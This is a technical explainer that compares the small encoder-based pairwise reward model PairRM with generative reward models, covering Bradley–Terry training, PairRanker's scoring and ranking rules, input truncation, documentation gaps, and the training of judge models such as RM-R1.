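# PairRM and Encoder-Based Pairwise Reward Models Compared with Generative Reward Models

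## What is a reward model, and which kinds are compared here?

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt as a stand-in for human preference. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need many judgements of which answer is better, and human raters are expensive. So they collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to evaluate other answers.

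PairRM is a small reward model of this sort. It was released on 10 November 2023, according to *llm-blender 0.0.2* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024). It has about 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), takes a prompt with two candidate answers, and outputs a score for each answer. Generative reward models are full language models, usually many times larger than PairRM, that give their judgement as text, often after written reasoning.

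Both kinds of reward model have the same uses. They can rank a set of answers from best to worst. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the user receives only the one the reward model ranks first; the example code from LLM-Blender, the project that publishes PairRM, uses ten. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the language model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers can also use the reward model to choose a better and a worse answer, then train the language model on that pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement-learning loop. In evaluation, the reward model compares two language models' answers to the same prompts to indicate which model is better.

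### From human choices to training data

*Reward model trained from human feedback*, the documentation for an open reward model from the volunteer chatbot project OpenAssistant, includes an example in which someone who has just come out of jail asks for suggestions about the future. One answer says how good it is to hear of the release, and the other says "Go back to jail you scum". A rater who picks the friendly answer produces one item of preference data, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A training set contains many thousands of these items.

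Raters are asked to choose between answers rather than grade them because they often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). Rankings also work, since any ranking breaks down into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. K answers yield K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairs from one prompt closely resemble each other, and that if they are scattered through the training data, the reward model overfits, meaning that it fits those examples at the expense of new ones. The remedy is to put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch and average their losses.

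A bare choice records which answer won but not by how much. Some developers add that information back. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the training loss, so that the gap in scores had to be larger when a grade 5 answer beat a grade 2 answer than when the win was narrow. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The form of the question used to collect preferences also affects the reward model. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports an experiment with two copies of RoBERTa-Large, a small language model. One copy learned from ratings and the other from rankings, and each then picked the best of 64 answers. When GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluated the picks by rating them, the copy that had learned from ratings scored higher, 47.7% to 42.0%. When it evaluated them by ranking, the copy that had learned from rankings scored higher, 47.3% to 43.9%. Human preference, as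 a training target, therefore depends partly on how one asks.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing practice of using language models instead of people to label preference data, mainly to save money. In an early case from 2022, the reward model learned helpfulness from human choices and harmlessness from a language model's choices. Reward models can also learn the wrong thing from synthetic data. OpenAssistant's reward models scored almost perfectly on one synthetic set of comparisons, and its developers suspect that some surface pattern reveals the chosen answer.

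### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden positive strength p and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a network that can output any number, so one writes p = e^r and lets the network output r, the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) then gives

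P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, so a Bradley–Terry score has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

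Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

averaged over the data. If the rater did choose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction also follows from the formula. The push that widens the gap between chosen and rejected is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already gets right with confidence hardly change it, and confident mistakes change it most.

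Giving each answer one number forces preferences to be consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. But real groups of raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dong and colleagues grant that the model may miss some of the complexity of human preference but defend it as a useful approximation. Partly because the approximation is imperfect, RLHF training subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts away from the version it started from.

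Different kinds of network can compute r in this formula. Designing one involves three separate decisions, and much of the confusion about PairRM comes from treating them as a single decision.

### Encoder or decoder

PairRM and the generative reward models are all transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer then updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, a step called attention.

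In an encoder, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it, while in a decoder it attends only to earlier ones. In the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy", an encoder's representation of "bank" can use "steep" to identify it as a riverbank. A decoder's representation of "bank" can use only "The" as context, although the representations of later tokens can combine "bank" with "steep" to capture the intended meaning.

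This restriction makes a decoder good at writing. It learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and it writes by doing the same thing repeatedly, adding each new token to the text. An encoder typically learns by filling in hidden tokens using the words on both sides, which prepares it well to represent a finished text but poorly to continue an unfinished one. Classification means giving a finished text a label or a score, so it doesn't require the model to continue the text.

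*Seq vs Seq* (2025) tests this directly by comparing encoders and decoders trained with the same recipe. The encoders were strong at classification and retrieval (finding relevant texts), and the decoders at generation. Training either kind further on the other's objective did not easily close the gap. These results make an encoder a reasonable starting point for a reward model, but they don't show which kind is better at predicting human preference. That task is harder than most classification and may depend on knowledge that a larger decoder has and a small encoder lacks.

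The attention pattern also affects how a model compares two answers. If a decoder reads the prompt, then answer A, then answer B, the tokens of B can attend to those of A but not the reverse, so the comparison has to happen at B's tokens or later. In an encoder, the tokens of each answer can attend to those of the other.

Encoder reward models are usually smaller than decoder ones, though they don't have to be. In 2023 *Peering Through Preferences* put decoder reward models at 10 to 100 billion parameters and those built on BERT, an encoder, at 0.5 to 1 billion. Researchers still build small encoders. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) presents some that start at 0.4 billion parameters, the same size as PairRM.

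### Pointwise or pairwise

A pointwise reward model scores each answer without seeing any other. A pairwise one reads two answers together and judges one against the other.

A model trained on pairs of answers usually scores each answer on its own, so it is not a pairwise model. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the network processes the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the loss then subtracts one score from the other. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), the paper that introduced PairRM, criticizes earlier rankers and InstructGPT's reward model because their training contrasted good answers with bad ones, but the network never processed two answers together.

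The argument for reading answers in pairs is that good language models produce answers that differ only slightly. Two short replies may share nearly all their words but differ greatly in helpfulness or harm, and even people find it hard to judge an answer's quality without another to compare it with. A pairwise model also doesn't have to follow the consistency that Bradley–Terry imposes, since an answer's score can change depending on which answer it is compared with.

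A pairwise reward model is less convenient than a pointwise one. Ten answers need only ten pointwise scores, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, though shortcuts can reduce that number. The verdict may also change when the two answers swap places, so Dong and colleagues randomise the order in their training data. Some applications also need a score for a single answer, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the pointwise form suits these better.

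### Score or text

A scalar reward model, which papers also call discriminative, outputs a number through a small added layer. To build one from a decoder, developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a layer that maps the last token's representation to a single number. They use the last token because it is the only one that can attend to the whole text.

A generative reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts tokens and uses it to judge. The simplest version needs no special training. A developer gives an ordinary chat model a question and two answers, then asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict token, which is "A" or "B" for the better answer or "C" for a tie.

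Dong and colleagues trained a decoder to read both answers and produce "A" or "B" without first writing an explanation. They estimated the chance that the first answer is better by dividing the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Although the output is a number, this report counts the model as generative because the number comes from the model's ordinary vocabulary rather than an added layer. Some designs are borderline, such as CLoud, which writes a critique and then produces a score through an added layer.

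A reward model that generates text can judge answers in pairs or one at a time, and so can one that outputs a score. The survey by Liu and colleagues classifies these two properties separately, listing Rubric-RM (2025) as generative and pairwise and AgentV-RL (2026) as generative and pointwise. Zhong and colleagues instead group models that take pairs as input with models that output several scores, which mixes a property of the input with a property of the output. They also list implicit rewards, which one can calculate from the probabilities of a DPO-trained language model without a separate reward model.

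The main combinations look like this:

| Model | Architecture | Reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | encoder | one answer | score |
| PairRM | encoder | two answers | a score for each |
| Usual RLHF reward model | decoder | one answer | score |
| RLHFlow's pair-preference model | decoder | two answers | probability of a verdict token |
| Prompted judge | decoder | one or two answers | text, often with reasons |

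The first row is OpenAssistant's model, and the fourth is the "A" or "B" model of Dong and colleagues. None of the encoders in the table write out their reasons, because encoders are not built to generate text. Larger models can also score pairs. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) includes DeepSeek-PairRM-27B, a scalar pairwise model with 27 billion parameters.

### Why PairRM against GPT-4 settles little

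LLM-Blender claims that PairRM agrees with human raters almost as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Even if this is true, it is hard to draw conclusions from it about encoders, pairwise reading or scores, because the two models differ in several ways. PairRM is an encoder that outputs scores, while GPT-4 as a judge is a decoder that outputs text. They also differ in pairwise reading if GPT-4 sees one answer at a time, but if it sees both, pairwise reading cannot explain any gap between them. GPT-4 is far larger, and PairRM was trained specifically on six collections of human preferences. LLM-Blender itself credits PairRM's result to both its pairwise architecture, with attention in both directions, and the quality and quantity of its data.

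A cleaner test would change only one thing between the models. OpenAssistant's model and PairRM come fairly close. Both start from the same encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, and output scores, but only PairRM takes pairs of responses as input. However, they were trained on different data. Dong and colleagues trained a pointwise scalar model and the pairwise "A" or "B" model from the same 8-billion-parameter decoder, LLaMA-3-8B, on the same data. The pairwise model was clearly better on reasoning questions, but it also replaced the score with a verdict token, so two things changed between the models.

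## How does PairRM compare two answers?

PairRM takes its design from PairRanker, which Jiang and colleagues built in 2023 to choose among answers from different language models. They collected answers to the same prompts from 11 open models and asked ChatGPT which were best. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21.22% of 5,000 prompts. A ranker that could find the best of the 11 answers to each prompt would therefore do much better than any single model.

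Earlier rankers scored each answer separately, which Jiang and colleagues thought would miss small differences between answers. SimCLS turns the prompt and the answer into one vector (a list of numbers) each and uses their similarity as the score. SummaReranker encodes the prompt and one answer together. In both designs, answer B cannot affect how the encoder represents answer A. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one calls it safe with alcohol and the other calls it unsafe. Separate scoring produces two nearly identical representations, and the final scores have to reflect the small difference between them. If both answers are in the same input, attention can connect "safe" with "unsafe" directly.

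### From text to scores

PairRanker joins the prompt and the two answers, y_i and y_j, into one sequence. Each of the three parts begins with a marker token and ends with another token. The encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, then processes the whole sequence at once.

PairRanker also uses the three markers for scoring. It keeps their final vectors from the encoder and ignores those of the ordinary words. Because a marker isn't a word, its vector comes mostly from the tokens around it. PairRanker joins the prompt's vector to the first answer's vector and feeds the result to a small five-layer network, which outputs the score s_i. The same network then takes the prompt's vector with the second answer's vector and outputs s_j. Since both answers go through the same scoring network, any advantage from being first or second has to come from the encoder. Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out the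 prompt's vector and averaging over tokens, but the arrangement described here worked best.

The confidence that y_i is better than y_j is the difference between the scores:

s_ij = s_i − s_j

If the scores are 1.4 and 0.2, s_ij is 1.2. Both scores apply only to this pair, so one can't compare the 1.4 with a score from another pair.

LLM-Blender's Hugging Face version of PairRM returns one number per pair, which is positive when the model ranks the first answer higher and negative when it ranks the second higher. In the project's example code, comparing "hi!" with an obscene dismissal as replies to "hello!" gives 1.90. Comparing "I hate you!" with "I love you, too!" as replies to "I love you!" gives −1.25. If these numbers are Bradley–Terry differences, they mean a rater has an 87% chance of preferring "hi!" in the first pair and a 78% chance of preferring "I love you, too!" in the second.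 That interpretation depends on the training loss, and published accounts of the loss conflict.

### Three versions of the training loss

The loss that Jiang and colleagues print in the paper is

L = −z_i log σ(s_i) − z_j log σ(s_j),

where z is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse one. The zero removes the worse answer's term, so only the winner's score affects the loss. A network could then make the loss as small as it likes by giving every answer a high score, without learning to tell good answers from bad ones.

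The appendix calls the loss binary cross-entropy, which normally has another term, −(1 − z) log(1 − σ(s)), for each answer. That term penalises a high score for the losing answer. The printed formula may omit it only for brevity.

The released settings differ from both. Jiang's *pair-ranker / config.json*, which contains the settings for the paper's own ranker, lists the loss as "instructgpt", as does the PairRM settings file on Hugging Face. The name suggests the loss used for InstructGPT's reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss −log σ(s_winner − s_loser). The table shows the value of each loss when a network cannot tell two answers apart and scores them equally.

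| Loss | Both answers score 2 | Both answers score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As printed in the paper | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Full binary cross-entropy | 2.25 | 5.01 |
| InstructGPT | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The network can lower the printed loss by raising both scores, even when it cannot distinguish the answers. Full binary cross-entropy penalises this heavily. The InstructGPT loss stays at 0.69 while the two scores are equal, and it fits how PairRanker uses the scores, since the ranking depends only on their difference. The settings are probably the better guide to which loss LLM-Blender used in training, but they give only its name and not its formula. If the name is accurate, PairRM uses the same loss as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and differs in that each score depends on the other answer.

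### Labels, pairs and order

Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker on pairs of answers labelled by an automatic measure, not by human raters or ChatGPT. Each training prompt came with a reference answer, and they labelled as better whichever answer had the higher BARTScore, which uses a language model called BART to estimate how well one text matches another. The design allows for several such measures at once, with a score for each that is then averaged, but the released version learned from BARTScore alone, according to its documentation (LLM-Blender's *pair ranker*). Of the automatic measures they tested, BARTScore agreed best with ChatGPT's rankings, with a correlation of 38.49 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

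A label of this kind means that one answer is closer to the reference, not necessarily that it is better. The prompts came from MixInstruct, a set of 110,000 examples that Jiang and colleagues assembled from four sources. ChatGPT wrote about 72% of the reference answers, GPT-4 about 21%, and people about 7%. PairRanker therefore learned mainly to recognise answers that resemble those of OpenAI's models.

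Eleven answers make 55 pairs per prompt. Jiang and colleagues also included the reference answer, making 66 pairs, but found that five random pairs per prompt were enough for decent results. Training on 100,000 prompts took two days on one GPU.

Encoders also represent the position of each token, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers in each training pair to train the ranker to ignore it. In their tests on news summaries, the ranker then picked the same summary in both orders more than 90% of the time. It was less reliable when the two summaries were close in quality, which is where reading two answers together was supposed to help.

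### From comparisons to a ranking

To rank more than two answers, one has to combine many separate comparisons. PairRanker can read every pair in both orders and put the results in a matrix, where M_ij is the confidence that answer i is better than answer j when i comes first. Here is a made-up matrix for three answers:

| | against answer 1 | against answer 2 | against answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
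| **Answer 1 first** | – | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| **Answer 2 first** | −0.8 | – | 0.9 |
| **Answer 3 first** | 0.5 | −1.1 | – |

If order had no effect, M21 would be −1.2. It is −0.8, so the confidence depends on which answer comes first, but answer 1 beats answer 2 in both orders. Likewise, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three.

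Jiang and colleagues describe three rules for turning a matrix into a ranking or a winner.

**MaxWins** counts wins. An answer gets a point for each positive number in its row, where it is placed first, and for each negative number in its column, where it is placed second. Answer 1 gets two points, one for M12 and one for M21, and loses both readings against answer 3. Answers 2 and 3 also get two points each, so all three tie.

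**MaxLogits** uses the size of the numbers as well. An answer's total is the sum of its row minus the sum of its column:

- Answer 1: (1.2 − 0.3) − (−0.8 + 0.5) = 1.2
- Answer 2: (−0.8 + 0.9) − (1.2 − 1.1) = 0
- Answer 3: (0.5 − 1.1) − (−0.3 + 0.9) = −1.2

MaxLogits ranks answer 1 first and answer 3 last, even though answer 3 beat answer 1 in their direct comparison. This is because, summed over both orders, answer 3 beat answer 1 by only 0.8, while the other two wins were by 2.0 each.

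**A single bubble-sort pass** avoids filling in the whole matrix. It puts the answers in random order, compares the first two, and keeps comparing the winner with the next answer until none are left. If three answers form a cycle, the random order decides the winner. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. In the order 1, 2, 3, answer 1 beats answer 2 and then loses to answer 3, so answer 3 wins. Whichever answer comes last wins, because the winner of the first comparison is always the one answer it can beat.

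The bubble pass needs only N − 1 comparisons for N answers, which helps when there are many. If the comparisons contain no cycles or ties, it finds the same best answer as MaxWins, whatever the starting order. Jiang and colleagues made MaxLogits the default in the paper and call it much better than MaxWins, but the differences in their appendix are small. On news summaries, those chosen by MaxLogits scored 47.39 for word overlap with a reference summary, against 47.29 for each of the other two rules. On a task that involved writing a sentence from a few given concepts, the bubble pass scored slightly higher than both. PairRM's settings file lists "bubble" as the inference mode, so the released model and the paper have different defaults.

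### What a cycle means for a reward scale

A scalar reward model that scores answers one at a time would get at least one of these three comparisons wrong. PairRM can represent all three, which is an advantage if raters really have those preferences. But a cycle can also come from noise. Answer 3's narrow win over answer 1 could easily be a mistake, and one can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often cycles occurred in their tests.

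MaxLogits scores depend on which other answers are present, so they are not on a single scale. In the example, answer 1 ranks above answer 3, but if answer 2 is removed, only the comparison between 1 and 3 is left, and answer 3 wins. In best-of-N sampling, an answer that the user never sees can therefore determine which of two others the user receives.

Reinforcement learning makes this more awkward, because the algorithm needs a number for each answer. The software package from Jiang and colleagues supplies one by comparing every answer with a reference answer, which by default is the longest in the set. Any fixed reference gives a consistent scale, but in a cycle the choice of reference changes the order:

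| Reference | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Answer 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Answer 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

In a cycle, each answer comes out on top once. Even without a cycle, rewards from two sets of answers to the same prompt are hard to compare if each set has a different longest answer, because the longest answer sets the zero point.

### How well PairRanker chose

Jiang and colleagues tested PairRanker on 5,000 MixInstruct prompts held out from training. For each prompt, they asked ChatGPT to compare all 55 pairs of answers from the 11 models. ChatGPT could choose either answer, call both good or call both bad. They then ranked the answers from 1 to 11 by number of wins. The table compares the answers different methods picked.

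| Method of picking | Mean rank | Pick in ChatGPT's top three |
|---|---|---|
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.12% |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.72% |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.54% |
| Highest BARTScore | 3.69 | 57.33% |
| Always Open Assistant, the best single model | 3.90 | 51.98% |
| Random | 6.14 | 29.05% |

PairRanker also matched ChatGPT's full ranking of the answers more closely than the other rankers did, with a correlation of 46.98, compared with 41.13 for SummaReranker, the next best.

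PairRanker did better than BARTScore, which produced its training labels, even though only BARTScore had the reference answer. A plausible explanation is that BARTScore makes many errors on single pairs, but a network trained on many labels learns the overall pattern in them without copying each error.

PairRanker looks weaker in direct comparisons with the two strongest single models, Vicuna and Open Assistant. Its pick was at least as good as Vicuna's answer on 54.76% of prompts, compared with 62.78% for Open Assistant's answer. Its pick was at least as good as Open Assistant's answer on 57.79% of prompts, compared with 64.77% for Vicuna's. PairRanker still had a better mean rank than either model, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why the two measures disagree.

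The choice of judge is a larger concern. ChatGPT made every comparison in this test, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford a large human evaluation. ChatGPT had also written most of the reference answers behind the training labels. If PairRanker had partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, and ChatGPT favours that style, the results would overstate how well PairRanker picks answers that people like. This probably affects the comparison with single models more than the comparison with SimCLS and SummaReranker, which are also trained rankers. Jiang and colleagues defend ChatGPT as a judge partly because it saw the reference answer, but the prompt template in the appendix has no place for one, so it is unclear whether it did.

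Tests on older language tasks provide better evidence that reading answers in pairs helps with small differences. Jiang and colleagues scored these tests against reference texts, without ChatGPT. In each task, a ranker chose among several outputs of the same model, and the table shows the improvement over the model's default output.

| Task | Average length of reference | PairRanker | SummaReranker |
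|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 70 words | +6.35% | +5.83% |
| Chinese–English translation | 31 words | +6.12% | +0.57% |
| Sentences from given concepts | 13 words | +2.45% | −1.23% |

SummaReranker nearly matched the pairwise ranker on summaries but failed on the two tasks with shorter texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that short outputs resemble each other more, so their differences are harder to detect when the encoder reads them one at a time. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only three tasks, and the rankers differ in other ways. SummaReranker has a more elaborate scoring layer and was trained to separate the best output from all the rest.

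### What changed in PairRM

PairRM has the same architecture and encoder as PairRanker. The two models differ in their training data and in the length of text they can take, according to a Hugging Face reply to nefelibata-mu's *What's the difference between llm-blender/PairRM and llm-blender/pair-ranker?* PairRM learned from six existing preference datasets, listed in LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, rather than from MixInstruct or BARTScore labels.

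| Dataset | What the pairs contain | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| summarize_from_feedback | summaries | people |
| webgpt_comparisons | answers written with the help of web searches | people |
| hh-rlhf | chatbot replies, compared for helpfulness or harmlessness | people |
| chatbot_arena_conversations | replies from two randomly chosen chatbots | people |
| UltraFeedback | answers from several language models | AI |
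| synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise | synthetic answers to instructions | probably not people |

LLM-Blender describes all six datasets as human-preference data, but only four are. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the documentation for another small encoder trained on UltraFeedback, warns that the data have a known bias related to length and elaboration. The name synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise refers to GPT-J, an open language model, and suggests that no human rater made the choices. This is probably also the synthetic dataset that OpenAssistant's developers suspected of containing a telltale surface pattern.

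Trained on the new data, PairRM estimates which answer a rater would choose, whereas PairRanker estimated which was closer to a reference answer. The ratings came from a mixture of crowd workers judging summaries, users voting on chatbots, and GPT-4. PairRM is therefore a reward model in the usual sense, and PairRanker's results on MixInstruct may not apply to it.

### Long prompts and long answers

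PairRanker accepted up to 128 tokens for the prompt and 128 for each answer. This was enough for typical MixInstruct examples, where prompts averaged 20 tokens and reference answers 66. PairRM raised the limits to 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each answer, or 2,048 in total. In English, 412 tokens is about 300 words, and many chatbot answers are longer.

In the Hugging Face version of PairRM, LLM-Blender's code first cuts the prompt to 1,224 tokens if necessary, then divides the rest of the 2,048-token limit equally between the two answers. Each answer therefore has room for at least 412 tokens, and more if the prompt is shorter. A 48-token prompt, for example, leaves 1,000 tokens for each answer.

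When a text is too long, the code removes the end. If a problem statement takes up the full 1,224 tokens and two solutions are 700 tokens each, PairRM receives only the first 412 tokens of each solution. The missing 288 tokens include the final results, so an error near the end of a solution is not in the input. If both solutions start with the same 412 tokens, PairRM receives identical texts, and any preference between them can only come from their positions.

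Cutting the end can do even more damage to a prompt. People often paste in a long document and put their question after it. If the document alone exceeds 1,224 tokens, the question is cut off, and PairRM compares the two answers without it. The developer maywell called this a serious problem in *Better Implementation of PairRM* and retrained the model with several changes. The new version cuts the beginning of an overlong conversation instead of the end, and has room for 2,030 tokens of prompt and at least 670 of each answer.

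The same input limit applies to conversations with several turns. To compare two conversations, LLM-Blender's code combines all the user's messages into one prompt and joins each chatbot's replies into one long answer. Both conversations must contain the same user messages. PairRM then compares the two answers once. If they are too long, the latest replies are cut first.

### Gaps in the documentation

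LLM-Blender has published PairRM's weights, some of its settings and the names of its datasets, but not enough to repeat the training. The model description omits the number of pairs from each dataset, so readers can't tell how much of the training signal came from people and how much from GPT-4. It also omits how the project handled ties and how it turned ratings of several answers into pairs. The list of datasets is uncertain too, because the main page lists a synthetic set called synthetic-instruct-gptj-pairwise, while the page for the Hugging Face version lists a different one, instruct-synthetic-prompt-responses.

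A user on Hugging Face asked the project to release the combined pairs, which would be useful for checking both the quality of the data and the mixture. When maywell prepared data for the retrained version, maywell found and removed a fair number of empty chatbot answers. Training on many empty answers teaches a model the easy preference for some text over none, which helps little with the subtle comparisons PairRM was designed for.

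The documentation has no figure for how often PairRM picks the same winner when the two answers are swapped. The figure of more than 90% comes from a ranker that Jiang and colleagues trained on news summaries, with different labels and shorter texts. Developers can measure this on their own data by running each pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes.

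## How do generative reward models judge, and how are they trained?

A developer can take a generative reward model's verdict from the letter it writes as its answer or from the probability it assigns to that letter. The developer can also have the model write out its reasons before it answers.

A pair of answers from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, including red or yellow skin lesions and vision loss. Answer B lists seven, explains each one and advises the user to see a doctor. *RM-R1* treats B as the correct choice.

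### Prompting a model to choose

A prompted judge, also called LLM-as-a-judge, is an ordinary chat model instructed to compare two answers and write "A" or "B". The developer can change the instruction for each use. *Think-RM* (2025) describes instructions that ask for a score for one answer, a choice between two, or a graded preference from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which answer is better and the size shows by how much. The instruction can also set the standard of judgement. For the sickle-cell pair, a developer building a tool for doctors might ask for the fuller list, and the model could choose A, while a developer building a tool for patients might ask for the clearer explanation, and the same model could choose B.

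A single letter carries little information. The model writes the same "B" whether it was almost evenly split or nearly certain.

### The probability of the verdict token

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The "A" or "B" model of Dong and colleagues turns these probabilities into a reward. If x is the prompt and y_A and y_B are the answers, the reward for A over B is

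r = p("A" | x, y_A, y_B) / [p("A" | x, y_A, y_B) + p("B" | x, y_A, y_B)].

Suppose that for the sickle-cell pair, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Then r is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6, which narrowly favors A.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) uses the verdict token in this way to judge pairs of answers. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does the same for single answers. The model is prompted to say whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes".

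Without written reasoning, this is closer to PairRM than it looks. The model starts with a raw score z for each token, raises e to that power, and divides by the total over the vocabulary to get a probability. The total cancels in the ratio above, which leaves

r = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the raw scores of the two tokens in place of the scores of the two answers. Apart from size and the direction of attention, the main difference from PairRM is the layer that produces the two numbers. A verdict token needs no new scoring layer, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this matters because training one can distort what the language model already learned and make it less reliable on unfamiliar data.

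### Reasoning before the verdict

If the model writes a chain of thought before its verdict, the verdict token can attend to it. The model can then compare the responses in steps and use the intermediate results, instead of reaching a verdict in one pass.

For the sickle-cell question, RM-R1 generated a rubric, or list of judging criteria, that weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It wrote that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease, and chose B. Another version of the model, not trained on example judgements, generated a rubric that omitted accuracy. It chose A, citing the wide range of symptoms in the list.

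RM-R1's choice matches the label, but one of its reasons is doubtful. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and medical guides commonly list vision problems among its symptoms.

Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs on the same pair can produce different reasoning and different verdicts. Zhang and colleagues use this by sampling K chains of thought, v_1 to v_K, and averaging the resulting scores:

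r = (1/K) × Σ p("Yes" | x, y, v_i).

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes, and they set K to 32. It works equally well for pairs. If three judgements of the sickle-cell answers put the probability of B at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65 and B wins. The average is probably also a better guide to confidence than any single run, because a judgement whose reasoning favours B will almost always end in "B".

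Voting helps most when the errors are independent. If each judgement is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent judgements is right 78% of the time. But a model that is wrong about sickle-cell disease will probably be wrong in most of its samples, and voting can't remove an error that most of the samples share.

### How to train a judge

Prompting relies entirely on what the model already knows. Trained judges usually do better, and developers train them in two main ways.

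**Supervised learning** raises the probability the model assigns to a correct output. In the simplest version, that output is only the verdict token, and the loss is −log p(correct verdict). Zhang and colleagues add a second loss term that trains the same model to write correct solutions, hoping that learning to solve problems will improve its ability to check solutions, and vice versa.

The output can also be a full written judgement that ends in the verdict. The loss then sums −log p over every token. In a 300-token judgement, the verdict is only one of the 300 terms, so the model mostly learns to write like its examples, and their quality matters a great deal.

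Most preference datasets record choices without reasons, so developers have to get the written judgements elsewhere. A cheap method is to have a language model write them, then keep only those that reach the right verdict. But a guess is right half the time, so poor judgements can pass this filter, and Zhang and colleagues found that many did. They improved the judgements by showing the model a reference solution as it wrote, then leaving that solution out of the training input.

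Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, filter further. Among the judgements with the right verdict, they keep the one with the highest value of

R* = (average token probability of the reasoning) × (average token probability of the verdict).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the verdict in each of two judgements, but the reasoning tokens average 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, the filter keeps the first. This favours reasoning that the model is likely to generate, and an incorrect judgement can score as high as a correct one if the model is equally confident in both.

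**Reinforcement learning** needs only the preferred answer as a label. The model writes several judgements of the same pair, and each earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each judgement with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and five of seven judgements are right. The mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.90, so each right judgement gets an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right judgements and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the pair contributes nothing to training. Chen, Gao and colleagues skip such pairs.

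Every token in a judgement has the same advantage, so if the verdict is right, a false claim about vision loss gets as much credit as the true claims around it.

### RM-R1

RM-R1 is a family of generative reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which combines both kinds of training. Its prompt tells the model to sort each question into one of two types:

- **Chat** covers open-ended conversation, rewriting, safety and general requests for help. The model writes a rubric for the question, gives each criterion a weight, explains the weights and compares the answers on each criterion.
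- **Reasoning** covers mathematics, code and questions that need several steps or specialist knowledge. The model solves the problem itself, then checks both answers against its own solution.

In both cases it quotes or summarises the answers as evidence and ends with "A" or "B".

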